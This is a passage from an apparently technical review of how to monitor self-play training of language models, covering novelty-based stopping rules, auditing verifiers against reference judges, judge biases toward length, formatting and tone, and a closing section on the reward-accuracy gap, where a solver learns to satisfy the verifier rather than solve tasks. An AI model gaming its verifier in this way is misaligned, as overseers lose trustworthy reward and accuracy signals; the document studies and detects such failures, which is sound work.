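Averaging over this round's texts turns the first term on the right into this round's entropy, H(P_new). The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The model's average loss on the last round's own texts is H(P_old), and subtracting it gives

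gain = KL(P_new ‖ P_old) + H(P_new) − H(P_old)

The KL divergence is never negative, but the entropy change can be, and the two can cancel. Suppose the last round had four equally common types of task, this round has only one of them, and differences within a type do not matter. Entropy falls from log 4, about 1.39 nats, to zero. The KL divergence is log(1 ÷ ¼), which is also log 4, so the gain is zero even though three of the four types have disappeared. This happens because the fitted model gives every type a probability of one quarter, which makes the remaining type exactly as hard to predict as the average task in the last round.

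When the old types were not equally common, the result depends on which one survives.

| Shares of the types last round | This round | KL divergence | Entropy change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | One type only | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | Most common type only | 0.69 | −1.21 | −0.52 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | All four equally | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
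| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | One of the rarest types only | 2.08 | −1.21 | 0.87 |

A round that collapses onto a rare type produces more than twice the gain of a round spread evenly over all four types, so the gain cannot replace a measure of variety within the round.

Estimating the two parts separately takes little extra work, because the next round will need a small model fitted to this round's data anyway. That model's loss on held-out texts approximates this round's entropy. Subtracting that loss from the older model's loss on the same texts approximates the KL divergence.

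### Does the gain give early warning?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds and tested it on held-out problems from MATH. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The gain reached zero in round 3 and then fluctuated around it. Reward variance, policy entropy, distinct n-grams and self-BLEU, which other researchers use to monitor training, also fluctuated but showed no clear change before the decline.

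This is limited evidence against the four signals, because it comes from one run and Wang and colleagues give an alarm threshold only for the gain. A fairer test would apply the same kind of threshold to all five signals and count missed and false alarms over many runs. Distinct n-grams and self-BLEU also compare texts only within a round, so they need not change when each round resembles the one before.

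Wang and colleagues also leave unclear what kind of run this was. They first describe it as R-Zero with its original settings, and later as a plain loop that checks answers against ground truth. R-Zero has no ground-truth answers, and they do not explain where such answers to newly written questions would come from. Their separate R-Zero run peaks in round 9.

The one-round warning rests on a small difference. The next table gives results from eight attempts at each of 500 problems.

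| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between rounds 3 and 4, which could be random variation between attempts. Accuracy had already fallen by almost five points in round 8, although Wang and colleagues date the decline from round 9, which would mean six rounds of warning.

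They attribute the decline to self-distillation, in which the solver's rarer correct solutions gradually disappear. This fits the fall in pass@8 from 75.4% to 55.6% and the loss of distinct solutions. Self-distillation does not fully explain the 14-point fall in pass@1, because a solver that concentrates on its most frequent answers should still solve the problems where those answers are right. Faulty questions or the training settings may have contributed. For instance, the learning rate was ten times the one Li and colleagues used for the same base model in *Questioning the Questions*.

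Wang and colleagues also argue that a closed loop must eventually run out of new information. The loop derives both its data and its updates from the model's own parameters, so neither can add information about a skill that the parameters don't already contain. This argument assumes that the loop receives no outside signals, such as true answers, so it does not cover their own plain loop. It also does not rule out early improvement, since training can make existing knowledge easier to use without adding more.

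### Using the gain to stop a run

The stopping rule ends training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of the first round's gain for two rounds in a row. Wang and colleagues applied it to 15-round runs of six methods without changing the training. The methods were the plain loop, three described earlier, STaR (which trains a model on its own correct solutions) and SPIN (which trains a model to tell its own answers from human ones). In every run, the gain first fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

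The table gives accuracy on MATH, with the chosen round in brackets. Validation stopping ends a run when held-out accuracy has not improved for two rounds and returns the best checkpoint.

| Method | Best checkpoint | Stopped by the gain | Validation stopping | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 28.93 |
| STaR | 45.43 (9) | 44.87 (6) | 45.18 (8) | 36.37 |
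| SPIN | 47.55 (7) | 46.61 (6) | 47.55 (7) | 37.41 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27 (9) | 47.22 (7) | 48.11 (8) | 41.58 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 (9) | 47.86 (8) | 48.62 (10) | 44.32 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 (8) | 48.36 (7) | 49.58 (9) | 45.47 |
| Average | 47.15 | 46.32 | 47.01 | 39.01 |

The gain rule raised average accuracy from 39.01 at round 15 to 46.32, within 0.83 points of the best checkpoints. But round 15 is a weak baseline, since anyone watching a benchmark would have kept an earlier checkpoint. Validation stopping matched the gain rule on the plain loop and beat it in the other five runs. Wang and colleagues do not test a fixed limit of six or seven rounds, which might also have avoided most of the decline.

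Unlike validation stopping, the gain rule needs no labelled problems, and it ends training sooner. It stopped the runs after 6.3 rounds on average, while validation stopping needed about 9.7 because it has to train for two rounds past the checkpoint it returns. The gain rule therefore saved about a third of the training, with a loss of 0.7 points. Computing the gain took 0.35 GPU-hours per round, about 4% of the GPU time for a round with a 4-billion-parameter solver and about 1% with a 14-billion-parameter solver.

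The rule stopped before the peak in five of the six runs, so when the gain is low, it is better to evaluate the solver more often instead of ending the run immediately, at least where a held-out benchmark exists.

Several checks support the timing of the alarm, which also came one round before the peak with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and with Qwen3-4B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. When Wang and colleagues resampled a quarter of each round's data 1,000 times, 77.6% of the trials stopped in the same round as the full data, and none differed by more than two rounds. Text length could distort the gain because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. When they matched the lengths and standardised the formatting, 93.1% of trials still stopped in the same round.

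### How the gain can mislead

In another test, Wang and colleagues switched a run from mathematics to Python partway through. When they kept the small model from the last mathematics round, the alarm came two rounds after accuracy peaked. That model rated every Python task as new, however repetitive the tasks were. Refitting it on the first Python round restored the one-round warning. A monitor should therefore refit the model whenever the kind of task changes.

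Nonsense also scores as new, because the gain measures how hard a text is to predict, not whether a solver could learn from it. If 5% of a round's texts turn into gibberish that adds four nats per token, and nothing else changes, the gain rises by 0.2. Questions with contradictory conditions could have a similar, smaller effect if the contradictions are of a new kind. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether answers are right. Reading the 50 highest-scoring texts each round is a quick way to see what is producing the gain.

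The gain compares each round only with the one before, so if a proposer alternated between two sets of problems, every round would score as new. *R-Diverse* reports this kind of cycling between rounds. Fitting a second small model to a sample from all earlier rounds would detect the repetition, as would *R-Diverse*'s memory of earlier questions.

The threshold depends on the first round's gain, which is measured against a round zero. Wang and colleagues do not say what data round zero contains. If it contained human-written problems, the first gain could be large and the alarm would come early. If it contained output from an untrained proposer, the first gain might be so small that the threshold falls below the measurement error. The choice may matter less than these cases suggest. Varying the fraction from 0.05 to 0.3 changes the threshold as much as a sixfold change in the first gain would,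 and it moved the final mathematics average by only 1.1 points.

That last figure comes from ATRI, Wang and colleagues' full training method, which also uses the gain to weight the data. ATRI multiplies the advantage of each question or answer by its gain, or by zero if the gain is negative. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average was 50.18 with neither component, 51.27 with weighting alone, 52.49 with the stopping rule alone and 53.55 with both. Weighting seems to help, but it also gives the proposer larger updates for text that is hard to predict, so a run that uses weighting needs a different measure of novelty for monitoring.

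All the evidence for the gain comes from the group that proposed it, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Replication would be useful for two reasons. First, the group's R-Zero run peaked in round 9, while the run reported by Li and colleagues peaked in round 3 and fell from 49.10 to 34.60 by round 10, so the alarm has not been tested on such an early decline. Second, the group reran R-Zero, R-Diverse and Absolute Zero, and the mathematics averages are within 0.13 points of those in the *R-Diverse* paper at both model sizes. That is unusually close for new training runs with a reported standard deviation of up to 0.4.

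### Separating structure from noise

Liu and colleagues address the problem of nonsense in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues developed to measure how much structure a model of limited size can learn from a dataset. A model trains on one round's data, and epiplexity is approximately

Σ (loss when the model first meets a token − loss on the same token after training)

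Repetitive exercises might fall from 0.2 to 0.1 nats per token, gibberish from 5.0 to 4.9, and varied but learnable problems from 2.0 to 0.8. The learnable problems would then contribute 1.2 nats per token and the other two 0.1 each. Learnable information gain would rank the gibberish first.

The two measures also differ when problems repeat. If a proposer wrote the same rich set of problems every round, the gain would be zero, but epiplexity would stay high as long as each calculation started from the same untrained model. Epiplexity describes the content of one round, so checking whether that content is new requires a separate comparison with earlier rounds.

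To decide how long to train the model, Liu and colleagues add epiplexity per training token to loss per token on a held-out tenth of the data after each training pass. They report the epiplexity from the pass with the lowest sum. This follows the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

Liu and colleagues measured epiplexity in nine rounds of Absolute Zero training with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For tasks that ask the solver to write a program from examples, epiplexity in thousands of bits was 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77 and 474. The solver's reward on these tasks rose from −0.30 to −0.15 over the same rounds. Epiplexity also jumped between a low and a high level for the other two task types. They conclude that the amount of learnable information was unstable and that the reward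 did not reveal this instability.

The estimate may also jump between two values because of how they choose the training pass. They choose the pass with the lowest sum, so when two passes have nearly equal sums, a tiny difference in the data can change the choice, and a later pass usually gives a much larger epiplexity. A real change in the tasks would be unlikely to keep producing almost the same two values. Using the same number of passes in every round would show how much of the instability is real.

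The experiment only partly supports using epiplexity as a warning signal. Liu and colleagues list rewards, but not benchmark scores, beside epiplexity, so readers can't tell whether epiplexity changed before any decline in those scores. They say that rewards rose for all three task types, but the proposer's reward for tasks that ask for an input fell from −0.15 to −0.46. They also caution that epiplexity has not been widely validated, that some of the structure it measures may be useless for the task, and that it cannot replace accuracy.

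They also calculated epiplexity for the same data with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The value rose with model size and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data. Comparisons between rounds therefore need to use the same model and training settings.

### Detecting problems the solver has already seen

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach and scores how new a problem is to the solver. A detector learns to recognise the problems in a record of past training data, and the proposer loses reward when it writes a question too similar to them. Unlike the gain, the detector can draw on several earlier rounds, so it could detect when the proposer returns to old problems.

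In Li and colleagues' implementation, the solver processes a question, and the average of its final-layer activations is the question's position in a high-dimensional space. The detector learns one central point in that space from questions used in solver training and others held back from it. To provide both groups, the proposer generates 20,000 questions per round, twice as many as the other methods in their comparison use. The detector is updated once per round, so it adds little computation beyond the extra questions.

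The share of each round's questions that the detector classes as seen would be a useful measure for monitoring. The held-back questions could be used to estimate how often the detector wrongly classes new questions as seen, although they come from the same proposer and may repeat the training questions. A single central point is also a crude summary of a varied curriculum. If past questions form two distant groups, the centre may lie between them, and a new kind of question near the centre could be classed as seen. The solver's activations change as it trains, so a fair comparison would pass the old questions through the current solver again.

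*OCNR* reports that the novelty reward prevents the decline on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Li and colleagues found at most a small benefit when they compared each method's best mathematics average from five rounds. With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero scored 49.10, OCNR 49.57 and R-Diverse 49.82. With OctoThinker-3B, OCNR scored 28.12, below R-Zero's 28.25. Comparing best checkpoints does not show whether OCNR prevented the later decline. Li and colleagues were also testing a rival method of their own.

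## Auditing the verifier against people or stronger judges

A reference judge has to audit a sample of the verifier's decisions to check whether tasks have the right answers attached, because a measure of novelty cannot show this. The audit gives the grounded accuracy of the training data and a record of the kinds of error that lower it.

### How to run the audit

1. Draw about 200 random tasks from those the gate admitted this round, divided into groups by pass rate, and a smaller sample from those it rejected. Save the solver's attempts and the verifier's verdict on each.
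2. Give the reference judge the task alone. The judge solves it several times without seeing the pseudo-label, the attempts or the verdicts, and its most frequent answer becomes the reference.
3. Allow the judge to reply that the task has no valid answer, and require it to name the missing or contradictory condition.
4. Compare the reference with the verifier's answer, treating equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.
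5. Have people settle the disagreements and also check a random sample of the agreements.
6. Include the same 50 tasks in every audit. If the judge's answers to them change, the judge has changed as well as the curriculum.

The judge works blind because a plausible wrong answer is easy to accept when someone else has already proposed it.

In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) used nearly this design to study DiagEvo, a variant of R-Zero that records the causes of the solver's mistakes and has the proposer write questions aimed at them. In each round they selected 200 generated questions and took the majority vote over 12 of the solver's answers as the pseudo-label for each. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, answered each question 16 times, and people checked its most frequent answer and corrected it if it was wrong. In a version without the record of mistakes, pseudo-label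 accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, a drop of more than four times the standard error of the difference.

In that audit, the solver voted after the round's training had finished, so the percentages describe the labels it could produce by then, not the ones it had just trained on. An audit should use the saved labels to measure the quality of the training data.

With 200 tasks per round and an accuracy of about 65%, a ten-point drop between rounds is roughly twice its standard error. A five-point drop needs about 740 tasks per round to reach the same ratio.

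Dividing the sample by pass rate shows where the errors are, but the auditor then has to weight each group by its share of the pool to estimate overall accuracy. Suppose 80% of the admitted questions have three to five matching answers out of ten, and the other 20% have six or seven. The auditor checks 100 from each group and finds 45 correct labels in the first and 80 in the second. The simple average is 62.5%, but the estimated accuracy of the pool is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 80% = 52%. Its standard error is 4.1 points, slightly more than the 3.5 points from an undivided sample of 200.

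Auditors should count wrong labels and ill-posed tasks separately. If 200 audited tasks include 120 with correct labels, 50 with wrong labels and 30 with no valid answer, then 60% of all tasks have correct labels, but 71% of the valid ones do. A better verifier could fix the 50 wrong labels, but the 30 ill-posed tasks need a stricter gate or a change to the proposer. Without the option in step 3, the ill-posed tasks would look like labelling errors.

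### What to compare for each kind of verifier

| Verifier | What the auditor compares | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The pseudo-label with the reference judge's own answer | Common mistakes; ill-posed questions |
| Program executor with tests | Accepted programs with extra tests and the task description; rejected programs by hand | Weak tests; time limits; strict output formats |
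| Judge model | Its choice between two answers with people's choice | Preference for length, formatting or a confident tone |

A majority-vote verifier grades every attempt at a question against the same pseudo-label, so one comparison per question is enough. The other two kinds of verifier can treat each attempt differently, so the auditor should sample attempts as well as tasks.

An executor returns a program's exact output, but a handful of tests may not establish that the program is correct. If a bug shows up on one in ten random inputs, five random tests will miss it 59% of the time, and 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time. Running accepted programs on many extra inputs and comparing their outputs with those of a trusted solution therefore takes little compute and finds most weak test suites. The auditor should also read some rejected programs, because a correct program can fail by printing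 its answer in the wrong format or running out of time.

An audit can miss rare errors. Finding none in 100 accepted programs is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to 3%.

### False acceptance, false rejection and chance agreement

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and a single accuracy figure combines both errors. Suppose an auditor checks 400 attempts and finds 200 right and 200 wrong. The verifier accepted 180 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so its false-rejection rate is 10% and its false-acceptance rate is 20%.

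Youden's index, J, is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. A negative J means the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

The share of the reward that goes to wrong answers depends on how often the solver succeeds, as well as on the verifier's two error rates. In the example above, 40 of the 220 accepted attempts are wrong, or 18%. If the tasks become so hard that only 40 of the 400 attempts are right, the same verifier will accept 36 of those and 72 of the 360 wrong ones, so two thirds of the accepted attempts will be wrong. An audit report should therefore give both error rates and the share of accepted attempts that are wrong.

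Agreement between a verifier and a reference judge can also look better than it is when one verdict is much more common. Suppose each accepts 90 of 100 answers. They both accept 85 and both reject 5, so they agree on 90%. Two parties that each accepted 90% at random would already agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

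Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The 90% agreement rate doesn't show that the verifier accepts five of the ten answers the judge rejects. If the verifier and the judge had each accepted half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so it can change between rounds just because the solver succeeds less often. J stays the same as long as the two error rates do, so it is the better number to track over time.

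### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

The reference judge is imperfect as well. Let m be the share of pseudo-labels that the judge endorses, s the chance that it endorses a correct label, and f the chance that it endorses a wrong one. Then

true accuracy = (m − f)/(s − f)

If s = 0.95, f = 0.15 and the judge endorses 63% of the labels, the true accuracy is (0.63 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.48/0.80, or 60%. A measured fall from 79% to 63% would then correspond to a true fall from 80% to 60%, so an imperfect judge makes the decline look smaller than it is.

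The correction also increases the standard error. With 200 labels, the standard error of m is 3.4 points, and dividing by 0.80 raises it to 4.3. If s and f are estimated from a separate set of 100 human-checked labels, 60 correct and 40 wrong, the total standard error is about 5.5 points. A judge that endorsed 80% of correct labels and half of the wrong ones would be nearly useless, since the sampling error alone would exceed 11 points. Judges also tend to make more mistakes on harder questions, so s and f from the first round may not hold in the fifth.

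When a judge solves the task itself, f is the rate of shared errors, where the pseudo-label and the judge have the same wrong answer. In the earlier example of a price that rises and then falls by 20%, a judge that also answered "unchanged" would accept the wrong label. People who review only the cases where the judge and the label disagree would miss this error.

Suppose the judge agrees with 130 of 200 pseudo-labels. People check the other 70 and find that 10 of those labels were right. If all 130 agreements were correct, the accuracy would be 140/200, or 70%. But people also check a random 30 of the agreements and find 3 wrong labels, which suggests about 13 among the 130. This lowers the estimate to 127/200, or 63.5%. The adjustment has a standard error of about 3.6 points because it rests on only 30 checks.

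A judge from a different model family should share fewer of the solver's errors, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Wei and colleagues used a Qwen judge for a Qwen solver, so their human check of every answer is more important.

Shared errors can also get past filters based on agreement. DiagEvo keeps a question only if its most frequent answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. In the price example, the votes split six to four, a ratio of 1.5, so this filter would discard the question. If one more attempt had made the common mistake, the split would have been seven to three and the wrong label would have passed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

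Solvers from three versions of the method answered the same 200 questions from round five. Pseudo-label accuracy was 65% without the record of mistakes, 72% with it, and 75% when training also used the runner-up rule. The first gain is a net 14 questions, which is convincing if fewer than about 50 questions switched between right and wrong. The second is a net 6 questions, which would be convincing only if fewer than 10 switched, so it is weak evidence for the rule.

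### R-Zero's two audits

Huang and colleagues audited R-Zero's pseudo-labels twice. The first audit, described earlier, used GPT-4o and 200 questions per round. The second used reference answers from Gemini. They mention a sample of 500 questions for the second audit, which is consistent with all the reported percentages. They also report figures for the version that uses one 4B model in both roles. Those figures probably come from the same judge, because the comparison repeats the Gemini results for the standard version.

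| Solver and judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GPT-4o | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | – |
| 4B, Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| 1.7B, Gemini | 69.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| 0.6B, Gemini | 70.6% | 53.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| 4B in both roles | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

Both judges found a large decline in the 4B run. In the GPT-4o audit, the ten-point drop from round one to round two is 2.3 times its standard error, but the six-point drop from round two to round three is only 1.3 times. With the larger Gemini sample, all three drops can be distinguished from sampling noise, at 4.9, 2.3 and 2.1 times their standard errors.

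For the same model and round, Gemini's figures are 8 to 14 points lower than GPT-4o's. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, since the gaps in rounds two and three are more than three times their standard errors. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

GPT-4o may have given higher figures than Gemini because it shares more of the solver's mistakes. If the two audits had covered the same questions in round three and Gemini had always been right, GPT-4o would have had to endorse at least 28% of the wrong labels to reach 63%. Gemini's own mistakes could also have lowered its figures, because a judge that answers wrongly will usually reject a correct label. The questions may have differed too, since Huang and colleagues state that the GPT-4o sample came from the filtered data but not whether the Gemini sample did. Finally, the judges may have treated ill-posed questions differently.

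The level of accuracy in R-Zero is uncertain by more than ten points, though the downward trend is well supported. A sample of questions that people had checked would have removed most of this uncertainty. If the judge has to change during a run, both judges should audit the same round so that the switch isn't mistaken for a drop in quality.

Labels were less accurate in every round when one model both wrote and solved the questions than when separate models did. The gap grew from 7.6 points in round one to 16.2 points in round three. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. The single model's benchmark scores fell again in round four, although label accuracy stayed at about 33%, so a solver can keep getting worse after label accuracy stops falling.

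### Is there an accuracy level at which decline begins?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the decline does not start at a single level of label accuracy. The 0.6B model began to decline after round one, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model improved until round three, when 48.8% were. They suspect that label errors are only part of the cause, and that training on self-generated data also reduces diversity and amplifies the model's biases.

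Their comparison uses the labels from each model's best round. But by their description of the question sets, the decline came with the next round's labels, which were 53.4% accurate for the 0.6B model and 42.2% for the 4B model. The evidence against a common threshold is then that the 0.6B model got worse with labels that were 53.4% accurate, while the 4B model held steady with labels that were 48.8% accurate. The difference between those two accuracies is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

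For monitoring, a continuing fall in accuracy under one unchanged judge is more informative than any particular level. Such a fall is a reason to test the solver on held-out benchmarks more often and to have people look at the questions with the lowest agreement. A threshold just below 50% would fit both 4B runs, since the standard version held steady when accuracy was 48.8% and declined when it was 42.2%, and the version with one model in both roles slipped when it was 46.6%. However, two runs are far too few to establish a threshold, and it would depend on the judge, since accuracy in round three would have been 63% under GPT-4o.

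### How much verifier error training tolerates

The index J is also the average training reward for a right answer minus the average for a wrong one. The first average is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the second is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right answers therefore earn more on average whenever J is positive.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a theory of how the solver changes over a whole run. For each task, they track the total probability that the solver gives to wrong solutions. If J is above zero, this probability shrinks towards zero, and verifier errors mainly slow learning. If J is zero, the probability does not drift, and if J is below zero, it grows until wrong solutions dominate. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial verifier errors, they found the predicted change from learning to collapse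 at J = 0.

The slowdown depends on the difficulty of the task. Under GRPO with large groups, the average advantage of right attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the attempts are right, a perfect verifier gives a difference of 2.0, and the earlier example's verifier, with J = 0.7, gives 1.4, or 70% as much. If only a tenth are right, a perfect verifier gives 3.3 and the example verifier gives 1.6, less than half as much, so it loses more of the signal on hard tasks.

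In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues (2026) measured how verifier errors affect final performance by training Qwen3 8B on the Python exercises in MBPP with errors added to the verdicts. The average score late in training was within one percentage point of the score with clean verdicts at up to 20% noise, and within about two points at 30%. If those noise percentages mean that right and wrong verdicts flip equally often, J was still 0.6 at 20% noise and 0.4 at 30%, so Rad and colleagues' theory would also predict learning in both cases. Plesner and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses. They used several training seeds, but only one model and one set of exercises.

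These tolerances do not carry over directly to majority voting. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors during training, so they could partly cancel out. In majority voting, a wrong pseudo-label affects every attempt at the question in that round. In the price example, J is −1 because every wrong answer earns the reward and no right one does. J is 1 for a question with a correct pseudo-label.

Average J over all questions can then be positive while the solver learns wrong answers to many of them. If every wrongly labelled question were like the price question, average J would reach zero when half of the labels were right. Usually the solver also gives other wrong answers, which earn nothing. If half of the attempts match a wrong label, a fifth are right and the rest are wrong in other ways, J is −0.63 for that question, and the average reaches zero when about 38% of the labels are right.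 As a rough guide, a majority-vote run becomes risky when label accuracy drops to somewhere between 38% and 50%. Gemini's figures for R-Zero fall in that range in rounds three and four. The calculation ignores any effect that training on one question has on others, so it cannot establish that wrong labels caused the decline.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives evidence from real test suites that averages can hide concentrated errors. In a preregistered experiment, three groups of models trained with tests that were too lenient but still separated right from wrong programs on average. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, under these conditions, the share of wrongly accepted programs will not grow during training and wrong solutions will eventually disappear. The share did not grow in any group, but it shrank in only one. In the other two it stayed flat, even in a follow-up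 twice as long.

Performance on held-out problems stayed within the preset margin. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a static check could have identified beforehand. An auditor should therefore report error rates by task type as well as overall, and remove or repair the types where the verifier does worst.

All three studies used fixed collections of tasks. A self-play loop can tolerate less verifier error because the proposer can learn to write the kind of task that the verifier gets wrong.

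### Tasks without a checkable answer

Advice, essays and other open-ended tasks have no reference answer, so the verifier is usually a model that scores or ranks responses. The auditor checks whether the model's preferences match people's.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine such judges on 150 annotated comparisons, split equally among misleading length, formatting and tone. Judges that saw only the task and the answers chose the better answer 36% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task, they were right 64% to 84% of the time.

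| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average without rubric | Average with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% to 76% | 46% to 82% | 48% to 94% | 50% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% to 78% | 50% to 76% | 50% to 70% | 54% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% to 68% | 28% to 74% | 50% to 82% | 36% | 75% |
| RM-R1, a reward model | 58% to 78% | 34% to 50% | 50% to 66% | 47% | 65% |

The ranges give accuracy without the rubric and then with it. Each accuracy figure comes from 50 comparisons and has a standard error of up to seven points, so small differences between judges mean little, but the improvement with rubrics is large for every judge. The comparisons were chosen to be misleading, and a judge would probably do better on ordinary answers. But training tends to push a solver toward whatever the judge overrates, and a solver that learns to write longer or more elaborately formatted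 answers will produce more and more comparisons of this kind. When a model writes the rubrics itself, as in SCOPE, people need to check those too.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, audited a judge that trains along with the proposer and solver. The judge is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that gives each response a score. It learns from two kinds of pairs, and in both the method assumes in advance which response is better:

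- In role pairs, the solver and the proposer answer the same task, and the method treats the solver's answer as better because only the solver trains to answer well.
- In subtask pairs, the proposer splits a task into smaller parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The method treats the combined answer as better than the solver's direct one.

To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs from each round to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company than the solver. They presented each pair in both orders and discarded ties. They gave the judge separate criteria for mathematics, code, explanation, advice and writing, and told it to disregard length. They also asked it to flag broken output, such as repetition loops or answers that only restate the question.

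Claude preferred the supposedly better answer in 87.9% of role pairs in the first round and in about 66% later. For subtask pairs, the figure was 21.1% in the first round, stayed below 50% through the third, and eventually reached 70% to 80%. Chu and colleagues attribute the early failures to a solver that could not yet handle the subtasks reliably. They emphasise that one kind of pair was informative whenever the other was not. But the judge trained on equal numbers of both, so Claude agreed with the order of only about 55% of its first-round pairs, barely better than chance. An audit in the first round would have justified leaving out the subtask pairs until they became reliable.

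The judge's score on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, nevertheless rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run. It gained 4.8 points on the hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and lost 0.7 on the easy ones. The reward model was already strong before training and took only eight steps per round, which may have limited the damage from the wrong pairs.

With the judge frozen, the solver kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what a fixed judge could distinguish. However, the solver scored higher on open-ended tasks with a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge (19.6) than with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge (16.4), which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion because a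 weaker judge should have imposed a lower limit. Other language models graded the three open-ended benchmarks, two by comparing answers and one with a rubric, so the scores may partly reflect preferences that these models share with the judge.

Their audit covers the pairs that trained the judge and uses Claude as the only reference. A monitor also needs to check the scores that train the solver. One way is to have people choose between two responses to the same task that received clearly different scores, without showing them the scores. The sample should include pairs of similar length, so that a judge that merely scores long answers higher is not mistaken for an accurate one.

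Showing each pair of answers to a model judge in both orders reveals whether its choice depends on position. If the judge's choice changes with the order in 40 of 100 pairs, and it picks the expected answer in 42 of the other 60, the win rate is 70% when the inconsistent pairs are discarded and 62% when each counts as half a win. The auditor should report how many pairs were inconsistent, because discarding them removes the closest comparisons.

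People also disagree about open-ended answers, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. If two people make the same choice in 75% of pairs, and their deviations from the common view are independent, each follows that view about 85% of the time. A judge that always followed the common view would therefore match any one person in only about 85% of cases. If two people rate each pair, their ratings can be used to estimate this limit as well as to score the judge.

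*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. The proposer writes a task and a hint, and the solver answers once with the hint and once without. Training then makes the solver prefer the answer it gave with the hint. The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint lowers the average log-probability per token of the answer given without it. If the typical probability of a token falls from 0.6 to 0.5, for example, the reward before penalties is log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18.

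This quantity measures how much a hint changed the answer, not whether it improved it, so a misleading hint could also earn a high reward. Before training the solver, the method discards the half of the pairs with the largest shifts, along with hinted answers that are repetitive, far longer than the original or copied from the question. These checks remove broken text, but a fluent answer that follows a misleading hint would pass. The paper's theoretical guarantee holds only if the hinted answer is usually better.

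The audit should test that assumption by having people, or a judge with a rubric, compare the hinted and unhinted answers in pairs that survive filtering, without seeing the hint. More than 70% of the pairs in G-Zero's first round concern advice, writing and other tasks outside mathematics, code and explanation. Checking only the mathematics and code questions, which have definite answers, would therefore miss most of the training data.

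## Detecting a reward that has come apart from correctness

An audit at the end of a round shows how many tasks had wrong answers attached, but not whether the solver is earning more reward while getting fewer answers right. That pattern means the solver has learned to satisfy the verifier instead of solving the tasks. The reward-accuracy gap measures it:

gap = mean training reward − grounded accuracy

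The gap is the average reward for a batch of attempts minus the fraction of those same attempts that pass an independent check for correctness. If the average reward is 0.80 and 65% of the attempts pass, the gap is 0.15.

With majority voting, only wrongly labelled questions add to the gap between average reward and accuracy, because when the pseudo-label is right, an attempt earns the reward exactly when it is correct. Each wrongly labelled question adds the share of attempts that match the label minus the share that are right. Suppose 30% of questions have wrong labels, and on those questions 60% of attempts match the label and 10% are right. The gap is then 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.15. If the solver grows more confident in these wrong answers until it gives them every time, the gap doubles to 0.30, but you couldn't detect this from label accuracy, which stays at 70%.

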